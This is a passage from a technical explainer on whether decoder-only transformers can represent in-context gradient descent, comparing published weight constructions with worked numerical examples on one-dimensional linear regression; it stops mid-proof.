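# Can decoder-only transformers represent in-context gradient descent, and how do the constructions differ?

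## What would it mean for a transformer to run gradient descent on its prompt?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could handle many tasks after a few examples. Like nearly all large language models, GPT-3 is a type of network called a transformer. It is a decoder-only transformer, which means it processes a sequence from left to right and predicts what comes next at each position.

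Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model to data. It repeatedly measures the model's error and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Engineers train transformers this way. Since 2022, several groups have asked whether something similar happens after training, each time a transformer processes a prompt. The transformer's own weights are fixed at that stage, but its activations, the numbers it computes for this particular prompt, can hold a second, much smaller model that successive layers can improve step by step.

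The evidence that this is possible comes from constructions, which are explicit choices of transformer weights with a proof that the forward pass (one run of the prompt through the layers) carries out a stated algorithm. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction for a gradient step on a single example. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives one in which a single simplified attention layer takes a step on all the examples at once. Both papers call their procedure "gradient descent", but the two procedures can return different answers on the same prompt.

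### The linear regression test bed

In ordinary text it is hard to say exactly what task a prompt poses, or what the best possible answer would be. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got round this by replacing words with numbers. For each training prompt they drew a random weight vector $w$ in 20 dimensions and a series of random inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and computed the labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The prompt was the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, ending in an input without a label. The labelled pairs are the context examples and the unlabelled input is the query. A decoder-only model of the GPT-2 type, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads, had to predict each label from the pairs before it. Writing $T_\theta$ for the transformer with weights $\theta$, the training objective has the form

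$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(T_\theta(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i) - y_i\big)^2\Big].$$

Each prompt has a new $w$, so memorising old ones doesn't help, and the model has to get what it needs from the context. After training, its error on new prompts was close to that of least squares, the standard method for this problem.

That finding concerns the accuracy of the model's predictions, not how the model computes them. A direct formula, gradient descent and several other methods can all reach the least squares answer. Linear regression is useful here largely because statisticians know these candidate algorithms well and can compute what each would predict. But this setting differs from that of language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that models like Garg and colleagues' are trained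 on the same kind of task they are later given, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning from ordinary text that isn't arranged as regression problems.

### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_N$, called tokens, with one per position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called its residual stream, and later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added to it.

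Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between positions. Three matrices turn each token into a query vector $q_j = W_Q h_j$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. (This query vector is a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt. The shared name is unfortunate but standard.) The inner product $s_{ij} = k_i^\top q_j$ scores how well position $i$ matches what position $j$ is looking up. The layer converts the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ and adds a weighted sum of values to the token:

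$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + P \sum_{i} a_{ij}\, v_i ,$$

where $P$ is a further matrix, the output projection. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, whose contributions add up. After attention comes a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on every token separately: $h_j \leftarrow h_j + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_j)$, with $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. Standard transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own spread. Many constructions leave it out, though it can be put to work as a way of dividing one number by another.

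The constructions differ in how they get from scores to attention weights. Three functions matter:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & a_{ij} = s_{ij} \\
\text{ReLU:}\quad & a_{ij} = \max(s_{ij}, 0) \\
\text{softmax:}\quad & a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{rj})}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose one position has attention scores of 2, 0 and −1 for three others. Linear attention uses those scores as weights, ReLU attention uses 2, 0 and 0, and softmax attention uses about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a softmax head returns an average of the values, whereas a linear head returns a sum of products that can have either sign and any size. A gradient for linear regression is also a sum of products, so theorists start with linear attention. In practice, language models use softmax attention, normally with the scores divided by a constant that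 can be absorbed into $W_Q$. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, use ReLU attention, divided by the number of tokens, and describe the choice as a technical convenience.

The remaining ingredient is the mask, which fixes the positions that each token may read from. Take a prompt with two context examples and a query, one token each. In the matrices below, row $j$ belongs to the token doing the reading, and a 1 in column $i$ means that it may read from position $i$:

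$$
\text{causal: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{prefix: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{full: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Decoder-only transformers normally use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A prefix mask lets the context examples attend to one another regardless of order, and full attention lets every position attend to every other. With linear or ReLU attention, one can apply a mask by setting the forbidden scores to zero. This is not enough with softmax, because a score of zero still has a weight of $\exp(0) = 1$ before normalisation, so the sum in the denominator must exclude the forbidden positions.

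All three matrices have the same bottom row, so the query can attend to every example whatever the mask. The causal mask stops the first example from attending to the second. This matters when there are several layers, because the query then attends to tokens that earlier layers have already altered.

Some constructions use masks that restrict attention further. In *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) stop the query from attending to itself, because it has no true label and the layer would otherwise treat its placeholder as a real label.

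### Two ways to write the prompt

From here on it helps to have a specific case. Let the inputs be single numbers and let the two context examples be $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, followed by a query input $x_q$. There are two common ways to lay this out as tokens, shown here as columns:

$$
\text{joint: }\begin{pmatrix}1&2&x_q\\2&2&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{alternating: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&0&x_q\\0&2&0&2&0\end{pmatrix}
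$$

In the joint format, an input and its label share a token. Von Oswald et al. and Bai et al. both use this format, and Bai et al. add a flag to each token that separates examples from the query, so that a layer can distinguish a placeholder zero from a real label of zero. Garg et al. and Akyürek et al. use the alternating format, which puts inputs and labels in separate, alternating tokens and is closer to how text arrives.

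A gradient multiplies each input by the error on that example, which depends on the label, so the network needs the input and its label at the same position. The joint format already puts them in one token, but in the alternating format an early layer has to copy one to the other's position. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single attention layer, linear or softmax, can do this. Under a causal mask, the layer can only copy forwards, from an input to the label that follows it.

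The alternating format has the advantage that the label $y_i$ comes after $x_i$, so a causally masked model can predict every label before seeing it. In the joint format, every token except the query already contains its label, so the model makes a real prediction only at the query. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the alternating format with a causal mask and requires a good prediction at every position. One forward pass then solves a series of regression problems, each with one more example than the last. In the running case, the model first predicts the second input's label from $(1, 2)$ alone, using a fitted weight of 2, and then predicts the query's label from both examples, using a different weight.

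### Gradient steps on two examples

The small model for the running case has one weight $w$ and predicts $wx$. Its empirical risk is its average loss over the context examples. With half the squared error as the loss, and $n$ examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, means finding the $w$ that makes this as small as possible. For squared error the minimiser is the least squares answer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes it out for two one-dimensional examples: multiply each input by its label, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared inputs. In the running case that gives

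$$\hat w = \frac{1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 2}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{6}{5} = 1.2 .$$

Full-batch gradient descent approaches this value through repeated steps, each of which uses every example. Write $g_i(w) = x_i\,(w x_i - y_i)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $i$, which is the input times the error. Each step then subtracts a multiple of the mean gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{g_1(w) + \cdots + g_n(w)}{n} .$$

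The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a starting weight of $w = 0$, both predictions are 0, so both errors $wx_i - y_i$ are −2. Multiplying the errors by their inputs gives −2 and −4, with a mean of −3, so the weight moves to $0 - 0.2 \times (-3) = 0.6$. At $w = 0.6$, the errors are −1.4 and −0.8, the products are −1.4 and −1.6, and the mean is −1.5, so the weight moves to 0.9. Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.2.

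Single-sample SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one example per step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot g_i(w) .$$

Online gradient descent goes through the examples once, in the order they arrive, and takes one step on each. From $w = 0$, the example $(1, 2)$ moves the weight to 0.4. The error on $(2, 2)$ is then −1.2, its product with the input is −2.4, and the weight moves to 0.88. In the reverse order, the weight moves to 0.8 and then to 1.04.

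| Procedure, from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$ | $w$ | $L(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Two full-batch steps | 0.9 | 0.3125 |
| One SGD pass, (1, 2) first | 0.88 | 0.328 |
| One SGD pass, (2, 2) first | 1.04 | 0.232 |
| Least squares | 1.2 | 0.2 |

How many examples enter each gradient is a separate question from whether the steps continue until they reach the minimum, though discussions of in-context gradient descent often conflate the two. In the table, a single full-batch step uses all the data but leaves the loss at more than three times its minimum. Two single-sample steps, in either order, reach a lower loss. So proving that some layer "descends the empirical risk" does not prove that the network minimises it.

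Repeating the SGD pass indefinitely at the same learning rate does not give ERM either. The weight at the end of each pass settles near 1.05 in the given order and near 1.24 in reverse, because the last step pulls it towards the weight that fits one example exactly, which is 1 for $(2, 2)$ and 2 for $(1, 2)$. To reach the minimum at 1.2, the learning rate has to shrink. A transformer can also reach the minimum without gradient steps. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, constructs a two-layer transformer with linear attention that computes the least squares formula directly, using layer normalisation for the division. Suitable weights make its error as small as desired.

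Full-batch descent and SGD also differ in whether the order of the examples matters. Swapping the two examples doesn't change the full-batch result, because a mean doesn't depend on order, but it moves the result of an SGD pass from 0.88 to 1.04. Shen and colleagues argue that because in-context learning in real language models is sensitive to the order of the examples, it cannot be equivalent to an algorithm that ignores order. This counts against full-batch descent as an account of those models, but much less against single-sample steps. The mask in a decoder-only model allows the result to depend on order but doesn't require it. The query can still read from every example, and a single layer that sums over them gives the same result in any order.

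The papers scale their losses differently, so their learning rates can't be compared without knowing which loss each one uses. Akyürek and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in the loss, so a learning rate of 0.1 in their notation corresponds to 0.2 here. In their batch comparison, they also sum the gradients, whereas Ding and colleagues average them. In the running example, summing would double the first full-batch step, which would then reach 1.2.

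Constructions also differ in whether the network stores $w$. Weight-carrying constructions write an estimate of the weight into the tokens and update it from layer to layer. Residual-updating constructions never store the weight. Each token keeps its current prediction error, and every layer reduces the errors. In the running case, the labels exceed the predictions by 1.4 and 0.8 after the first full-batch step, and a network can compute the next step from those two errors and the inputs. ("Residual" here is the statistical term for a prediction error and is unrelated to the residual stream.) Both designs output $w x_q$ for the query, even if no activation ever equals $w$.

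### Representing, learning and matching an algorithm

A construction shows that a transformer can represent an algorithm, meaning that some weights make its forward pass perform that algorithm. It doesn't show that training would find those weights. Akyürek and colleagues say their theorems bound the size of network needed to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The weaker is that, for a given task, some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that the equivalence holds for whatever weights ordinary pretraining produces, and for any well-defined task. The constructions prove versions of the weaker hypothesis, but people sometimes cite them as proof of the stronger one.

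Whether a transformer can represent an algorithm is a separate question from whether training will find it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn et al., 2023) observes that implementing an algorithm requires quite specific weights, and that training is a non-convex search with no general guarantee of finding them. It is already clear that this search can fail in other areas. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can recognise regular languages, the patterns that finite-state machines can check, but acknowledges that this result overestimates what is learnable, since transformers are hard to train on such tasks. For gradient descent, Hagiwara called it "still unclear" in November 2026 whether trained transformers have acquired the implementations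 that theorists construct.

Comparing predictions is the most natural way to test which algorithm a trained model runs, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because different algorithms can give the same answer. If the learning rate in the running case is raised to 0.4, a single full-batch step from zero gives $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, which is also the exact least squares answer. The output on this prompt therefore can't distinguish a one-step learner from a least squares solver. If the examples are instead $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, the single step gives 0.8 and least squares gives 2. Real tests average over thousands of random prompts, which rules out coincidences like the first case, but two different procedures can still agree closely across all the prompts tested. Akyürek and colleagues state that their main measure, the squared difference between two predictors, captures only agreement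 in outputs.

For that reason, von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained and constructed models' weights as well as their predictions, and tested both models on inputs from outside the training range. Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, read out a prediction after every layer to see how fast the error falls with depth. They argue that it falls too fast for gradient descent, and that trained transformers behave more like a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

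## How can a decoder-only transformer take a gradient step on a single example?

Akyürek and colleagues prove their result for a network much like those in use: a decoder with a causal mask, softmax attention, layer normalisation, and an MLP whose nonlinearity is the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Their Theorem 1 concerns a prompt in the alternating format and one gradient step on one of its examples $(x, y)$:

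$$w' = w - \eta\,\big(x\,(w^\top x - y) + \lambda w\big).$$

The first term in the bracket is the gradient from the previous section, the input times the error. The second, $\lambda w$, is weight decay, which pulls the weight towards zero. According to the theorem, some transformer computes the new prediction $w'^\top x_q$ at the query's position, using a constant number of layers and a hidden size of order $d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. The hidden size is the number of entries in each token's vector.

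### Four operations, one layer each

The proof treats each token's vector as a column of scratch space, with separate rows for the input, the label and intermediate results. Four operations act on these columns:

- `mov` copies entries from one token to another at the same or a later position.
- `aff` multiplies two blocks of entries in a token by fixed matrices, then adds the results and a fixed vector.
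- `mul` multiplies two blocks of entries in a token, read as matrices.
- `div` divides a block of entries by the absolute value of another entry.

Lemma 1 of the paper shows that a single decoder layer can carry out any one of them, to a close approximation.

For `mov`, the attention has to select one position regardless of what the tokens contain. It can do this with position embeddings, which are fixed vectors added to the tokens to mark their places. Suppose position $i$ has the key $e_i$, a vector with a 1 in entry $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the query $N e_{i-1}$ for some large number $N$. Its score is then $N$ for the position just before it and 0 for every other. With $N = 10$, the third token gives the second a weight above 0.9999, so the head returns an almost exact copy. These embeddings need as many entries as the prompt has positions, whereas making every token attend to one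 fixed position takes a single entry.

The causal mask limits `mov` to copying from left to right, which is enough for the proof. Tokens to the left of the source have nothing to copy, but their attention weights must still sum to one. Akyürek and colleagues therefore give the softmax an extra, imaginary position with a score of 0, which absorbs the weight.

The arithmetic takes place in the MLP. Near zero, $\text{GeLU}(z)$ is close to $z/2 + z^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the squared term makes multiplication possible. For small $a$ and $b$,

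$$ab \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\text{GeLU}(a+b) - \text{GeLU}(a) - \text{GeLU}(b)\big].$$

The layer therefore divides both numbers by $N$ beforehand and multiplies the result by $N^2$ afterwards. To multiply −2 by 1 with $N = 10$, it works with −0.2 and 0.1 and gets −1.987. With $N = 100$ it gets −1.9999.

To keep the GeLU from distorting a value, `aff` adds a large $N$, which moves the value to a region where the GeLU hardly changes its input, and subtracts $N$ afterwards. To keep layer normalisation from distorting the numbers, it puts $N$ and roughly $-N$ in two spare entries. These dominate the spread of the vector, so normalisation divides everything by a nearly constant number, and the next matrix can undo this division. `div` instead uses $Nc$ and roughly $-Nc$, so that the spread is proportional to $|c|$ and normalisation divides the other entries by that spread.

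### From one example to a prediction

The proof of Theorem 1 applies nine of these operations in sequence. The table shows them for a prompt with the example $(1, 2)$ and a query input of 2, starting from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$ and no weight decay.

| Operation | Result | Token | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mov` | copy of $x$ | label | 1 |
| `aff` | $w^\top x$ | label | 0 |
| `aff` | $w^\top x - y$ | label | −2 |
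| `mul` | $x\,(w^\top x - y)$ | label | −2 |
| `aff` | $w$ | label | 0 |
| `aff` | $x\,(w^\top x - y) + \lambda w$ | label | −2 |
| `aff` | $w'$ | label | 0.4 |
| `mov` | copy of $w'$ | query | 0.4 |
| `mul` | $w'^\top x_q$ | query | 0.8 |

The gradient step happens at the label's token. The paper's appendix has a minus sign on the weight decay term, which would make the weight grow. With a plus sign, as in the table, the chain gives the update in the theorem.

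Every layer applies the same arithmetic to all tokens, so it also computes values in the other columns. The first input's token has a 0 where the label should be, so it ends up with a step towards a label of zero. This does no harm because no later operation copies the result to the query.

Two of the nine operations contain the starting weight $w$. The second uses it as a matrix, and the fifth writes it into the tokens from a bias vector. The starting weight is therefore one of the transformer's parameters. It is the same for every prompt, as is the learning rate, and only $w'$ depends on the example.

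The theorem covers the gradient on only one example, even when the prompt contains more. Given 40 examples, the construction takes a step on the one its position codes select and does not use the other 39.

### What further examples cost

After the ninth operation, the next input's token contains $w'$. If that input also has a label, the network can copy the input and $w'$ one place to the right and take another step there. Repeating this from left to right through the prompt, with one step per example, is online gradient descent. With $(2, 2)$ as the second example, the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.88, as in the SGD pass computed earlier. The network also makes a prediction for each input before it receives the label.

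The second step can't reuse the first step's layers unchanged. The first step computes $w^\top x$ with `aff`, which requires a fixed matrix, but $w'$ varies with the prompt. The network has to use `mul` instead, as it already does for the final prediction.

Akyürek and colleagues say that stacking groups of layers extends their result "straightforwardly" to several steps, but they don't state a theorem for that case. In the appendix, they briefly sketch the repetition, which takes order $n$ layers for one pass through $n$ examples. They also provide reference code that takes the steps in sequence and reuses scratch entries between them. The code needs a hidden size of order $n + d$. The $n$ would come from the position embeddings, which reserve separate entries for every layer.

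The paper also lacks an error bound for repeated steps. Theorem 1 describes an output "equal to" the prediction, but the softmax copy, the GeLU product and the handling of layer normalisation are all approximations. A larger $N$ makes them more accurate, until rounding wipes out small numbers added to $N$. Over many steps, each error affects the later gradients, and the paper doesn't work out how large $N$ must be. Bai and colleagues point out this gap and supply a bound for full-batch descent.

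For linear regression, the gap is probably harmless if the learning rate is small. Without weight decay, an error $\delta$ in the weight becomes $(I - \eta\, x x^\top)\,\delta$ after the next step. This is no larger than $\delta$ if $\eta \lVert x \rVert^2 \le 2$, so at worst the errors from successive steps add up. In the running case, the second step shrinks any error left by the first to a fifth of its size. Larger inputs require a smaller learning rate. If $x$ has 20 standard normal entries, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is around 20, so $\eta$ should be below about 0.1.

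Depth is a more serious problem. The construction uses nine layers per step, though a more careful design could merge some of the operations. Even with two layers per example, a prompt with 40 examples would need 80 layers. The main model that Akyürek and colleagues trained on prompts of that length had 16, so it can't have run this construction on each example in turn.

In principle, linear regression doesn't require so many layers. With $\eta = 0.2$, the example $(1, 2)$ turns any weight $w$ into $0.8w + 0.4$, and $(2, 2)$ turns it into $0.2w + 0.8$. Doing the first and then the second gives

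$$0.2\,(0.8w + 0.4) + 0.8 = 0.16w + 0.88 ,$$

which has the same form. A network could therefore combine neighbouring examples in parallel, then combine the resulting pairs, and so on, finishing in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For 40 examples that means six. The price is a larger hidden size, of order $d^2$, because each combined step involves a $d \times d$ matrix. The shortcut also depends on the gradient being linear in $w$, which is not the case for a neural network.

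### Ridge regression, one example at a time

Theorem 2 replaces the gradient step with an exact update for ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty of $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. For $n$ examples the solution is

$$w = A^{-1} b, \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad b = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

Inverting a matrix from scratch would be awkward for a transformer. But each new example only adds $x x^\top$ to $A$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula, published in 1950, gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

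$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} x\, x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x} .$$

The four operations can compute the right-hand side, which needs only matrix products, a subtraction and division by a single number. Storing $A^{-1}$ takes $d^2$ entries, so the hidden size rises from order $d$ to order $d^2$.

In the running case with $\lambda = 0.5$, the inverse starts at 2. The example $(1, 2)$ reduces it to 2/3 and gives a weight of about 1.33. The example $(2, 2)$ reduces it to 2/11 and gives a weight of 12/11, or about 1.09. This weight is the exact ridge solution, reached in a single pass. Unlike the result of an SGD pass, it doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because $A$ and $b$ are sums. The inverse starts at $I/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to be positive. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the solution approaches the least squares weight of 1.2.

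Like Theorem 1, this theorem covers only the first example. To process further examples, the network would also have to carry the running sum $b$, and Akyürek and colleagues again expect the number of layers to grow at least in proportion to $n$.

### A looped transformer that runs SGD as a program

A network can run its data through the same layers repeatedly instead of stacking new layers for every example. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) construct a 13-layer transformer with one attention head and feed its output back in as its next input. The number of layers stays the same however many examples or steps there are.

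The design imitates a small computer. Part of the input sequence is a memory that holds the examples, the current weight and the learning rate. Another part is a list of instructions, and a third is a scratchpad for calculations. Each instruction applies a built-in function, such as multiplication, to two memory entries and stores the result, or jumps to another instruction if a specified entry is zero or negative. Each pass through the 13 layers executes one instruction.

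The SGD program of Giannou and colleagues updates the weight after each example, although the formula that introduces it sums the gradient over all the examples, as in full-batch descent. Its first five instructions multiply $w$ by $x_i$, subtract $y_i$, multiply by $x_i$, multiply by $\eta$, and subtract the result from $w$. The next three change the memory addresses in the program's instructions to refer to the next example. The ninth advances a counter, and the tenth jumps back to the start. When the examples run out, six more instructions reset the addresses and counters for another pass through the data. The loop saves parameters but does much more computation, since each example takes ten trips through the loop, or 130 layer applications, compared with nine in the chain of Akyürek and colleagues.

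The addresses are binary numbers written with −1 and 1, so $n$ positions need codes of only about $\log_2 n$ entries, and an MLP can add 1 to an address to reach the next example. To fetch data, the scratchpad's token uses the address as its query vector. The inner product of this query with a position's code is largest when the two match, so if the scores are scaled up enough, the softmax puts almost all its weight on matching positions. The scratchpad's token is also a match, because its own key contains the same address. The head therefore returns the average of the scratchpad's old content and the new data, and the MLP recovers the new data by doubling this average and subtracting the old content.

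The same 13-layer design can train a two-layer neural network in context. The hidden layer computes $z = W_1 x + b_1$ and applies the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the second layer, with weights $W_2$, turns the result into a prediction. The program then runs backpropagation, passing the prediction error back through $W_2$ and multiplying it by the slope of the sigmoid to obtain a gradient for each set of weights. It stores the weights in memory and updates them after each example.

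To compute a sigmoid, Giannou and colleagues use the softmax. If one position has a score of $s$ and $m$ others have scores of 0, the first receives a weight of $e^s/(e^s + m)$. Adding $\log m$ to its score changes this to

$$\frac{m\,e^s}{m\,e^s + m} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 1} = \sigma(s) .$$

With $m = 2$ and $s = 0$, for example, adding the logarithm raises the weight from 1/3 to 1/2, which is $\sigma(0)$. (The appendix subtracts the logarithm, but the identity requires adding it.) Sums of sigmoids can approximate many other functions, so the method extends to other losses and activation functions. This extension generally requires the number of heads to grow polynomially with the number of examples and passes. Multiplication also relies on the softmax, which is nearly linear when the scores are small.

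Unlike Theorem 1, the results for this program allow many steps and state an error tolerance $\epsilon$. Giannou and colleagues argue that if each of $T$ operations adds an error below $\epsilon/T$, the total stays below $\epsilon$. This assumes that the matrices never magnify earlier errors. For matrices that do, they propose rescaling by the largest matrix norm raised to the power $T$, so the required precision can grow exponentially with $T$. Bai and colleagues count this construction, too, among those without a quantitative error bound for multi-step descent.

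The prompt for this network contains the SGD program as well as the examples. The construction therefore shows that a transformer with fixed weights can execute SGD when given the instructions, but not that it would do so when given only examples. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

Their network is also not decoder-only. It uses full attention, and the scratchpad, which comes first in the sequence, has to read examples and instructions to its right, which a causal mask would block. If the scratchpad were at the end, it could read everything, but the network could no longer write results back to memory, because the memory tokens would have to read from a later position. A causal version would need to keep everything that changes, including the weight, at the end of the sequence, and Giannou and colleagues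 don't construct one.

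## How does one layer of linear attention take a step on all the examples at once?

Akyürek and colleagues' network writes the weight into its tokens and uses nine layers to take a gradient step on one example. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs only one linear attention layer, with a single head and no MLP, to take a step on all the examples at once. This is possible because the layer changes the labels instead of the weight.

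Suppose a gradient step would change the weight from $w$ to $w + \Delta w$. The new error on example $i$ is

$$(w + \Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i = w^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i) .$$

The right-hand side is the error the old weight would make if the label were $y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i$. Subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from every label therefore has the same effect on the loss as taking the step. In the running case, with examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, the first full-batch step moves the weight from 0 to 0.6, and the errors become −1.4 and −0.8. The old weight of 0 makes the same errors if the labels, originally both 2, are changed to 1.4 and 0.8.

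### The four matrices

The construction uses the joint format, so token $j$ holds $x_j$ above $y_j$. Let $w_0$ be the starting weight. The matrices, in blocks, are

$$
W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I .
$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix computes the error of the starting weight on example $i$ and puts it in the label's row. The top row of $W_V$ is zero, so summing over the examples changes only the labels:

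$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top x_j .$$

A full-batch step on the squared loss changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

The inner product of $\Delta w$ with $x_j$ equals the sum in the attention update with the sign reversed, so the layer changes every label from $y_j$ to $y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j$. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

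The query's token goes through the same update. Its label entry starts at $-w_0^\top x_q$ and ends at $-(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_q$, which is the new prediction with its sign flipped. A final multiplication by −1 turns this into the output. With a zero start, the entry begins as the usual placeholder of 0, and the prediction after one layer is

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_q .$$

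This is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it is also a form of kernel smoothing, an older statistical method that predicts from the labels of similar inputs. Gradient descent and kernel smoothing give the same prediction after one step from zero, but they differ at the second layer, where the errors depend on an earlier prediction.

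The weights depend on the number of examples, because $P$ contains $\eta/n$. Linear attention doesn't normalise its scores, so a network built for two examples takes steps that are too large on a longer prompt. If the prompt repeats the running pair ten times, the sum grows tenfold and the first layer predicts $6x_q$ instead of $0.6x_q$. Dividing the scores by the number of tokens, as Bai and colleagues do, avoids this.

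The same layer can also fit some nonlinear functions. If an MLP first turns each input into a vector of features $m(x_i)$, the attention layer takes its gradient step on a linear model of those features. The MLP's weights stay fixed, so the step adjusts only the last layer of the implied model.

### Fast weights

The idea of attention as a temporary set of weights is older than transformers. In linear attention one can regroup the sum:

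$$\sum_i v_i\, (k_i^\top q_j) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_j .$$

The bracket on the right is a matrix that depends on the prompt, and the layer applies it to each query vector as an ordinary layer applies its weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, programs the "fast" weights of a second network by adding up such products of two vectors.

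In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the only non-zero block of the fast-weight matrix is $\sum_i (w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$, which is $n$ times the gradient of the loss at $w_0$. In the running case this block is −6, and multiplying it by $\eta/n = 0.1$ gives −0.6, the amount by which the layer changes a label for each unit of input.

Each token receives only the product of this matrix with its own input, which is one number when the label is single-valued. No token stores the matrix itself, so the design is a residual-updating construction. A layer can even avoid forming the matrix by computing the scores $x_i^\top x_j$ first, as standard attention does.

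Schlag and colleagues had already built gradient steps into a related layer. They replaced the plain sum with the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960, which changes a fast weight matrix $F$ by

$$F \leftarrow F + \beta\, (v_i - F k_i)\, k_i^\top .$$

This is a single-sample SGD step, with learning rate $\beta$, on the squared error of predicting the value $v_i$ from the key $k_i$. It requires a modified attention layer that updates $F$ token by token. Von Oswald and colleagues keep the plain sum and use errors as the values, which gives a full-batch step.

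Updating errors also suits linear attention because it multiplies three quantities taken from the tokens: a value, a key and a query. The change in a prediction is also a product of three quantities: the error on example $i$, its input $x_i$ and the input $x_j$ of the token being updated. The gradient is a product of only two, so a layer that wrote $w$ into the tokens would need a constant as the third factor. For example, Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, adds an identity matrix to the prompt so that plain linear attention can multiply two matrices. He then adds a bias matrix to each of the keys, queries and values, which lets attention output a product of two matrices directly, and uses this to build full-batch gradient descent for ridge regression. The bias matrices are the same size as the prompt, so they fit prompts of only one length.

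### Stacking the layers

Von Oswald and colleagues say that their layer "can be immediately stacked" to take more steps. Ding and colleagues found this extension unclear and thought it unnatural to change the labels, since in machine learning the labels normally stay fixed while the predictions change. In their proof, the label entry of each token is a prediction error.

Start from $w^{(0)} = 0$ and use the same matrices in every layer. The value matrix now only copies the label entry and flips its sign. Write $\delta_j^{(l)}$ for the label entry of token $j$ after layer $l$, with $\delta_j^{(0)} = y_j$. Each layer computes

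$$\delta_j^{(l)} = \delta_j^{(l-1)} - x_j^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\eta}{n}\, \delta_i^{(l-1)}\, x_i .$$

The claim is that $\delta_j^{(l)} = y_j - w^{(l)\top} x_j$, where $w^{(l)}$ is the weight after $l$ full-batch steps. It holds at $l = 0$, because the starting weight predicts zero everywhere. If it holds after layer $l - 1$, one can substitute it into both terms on the right:

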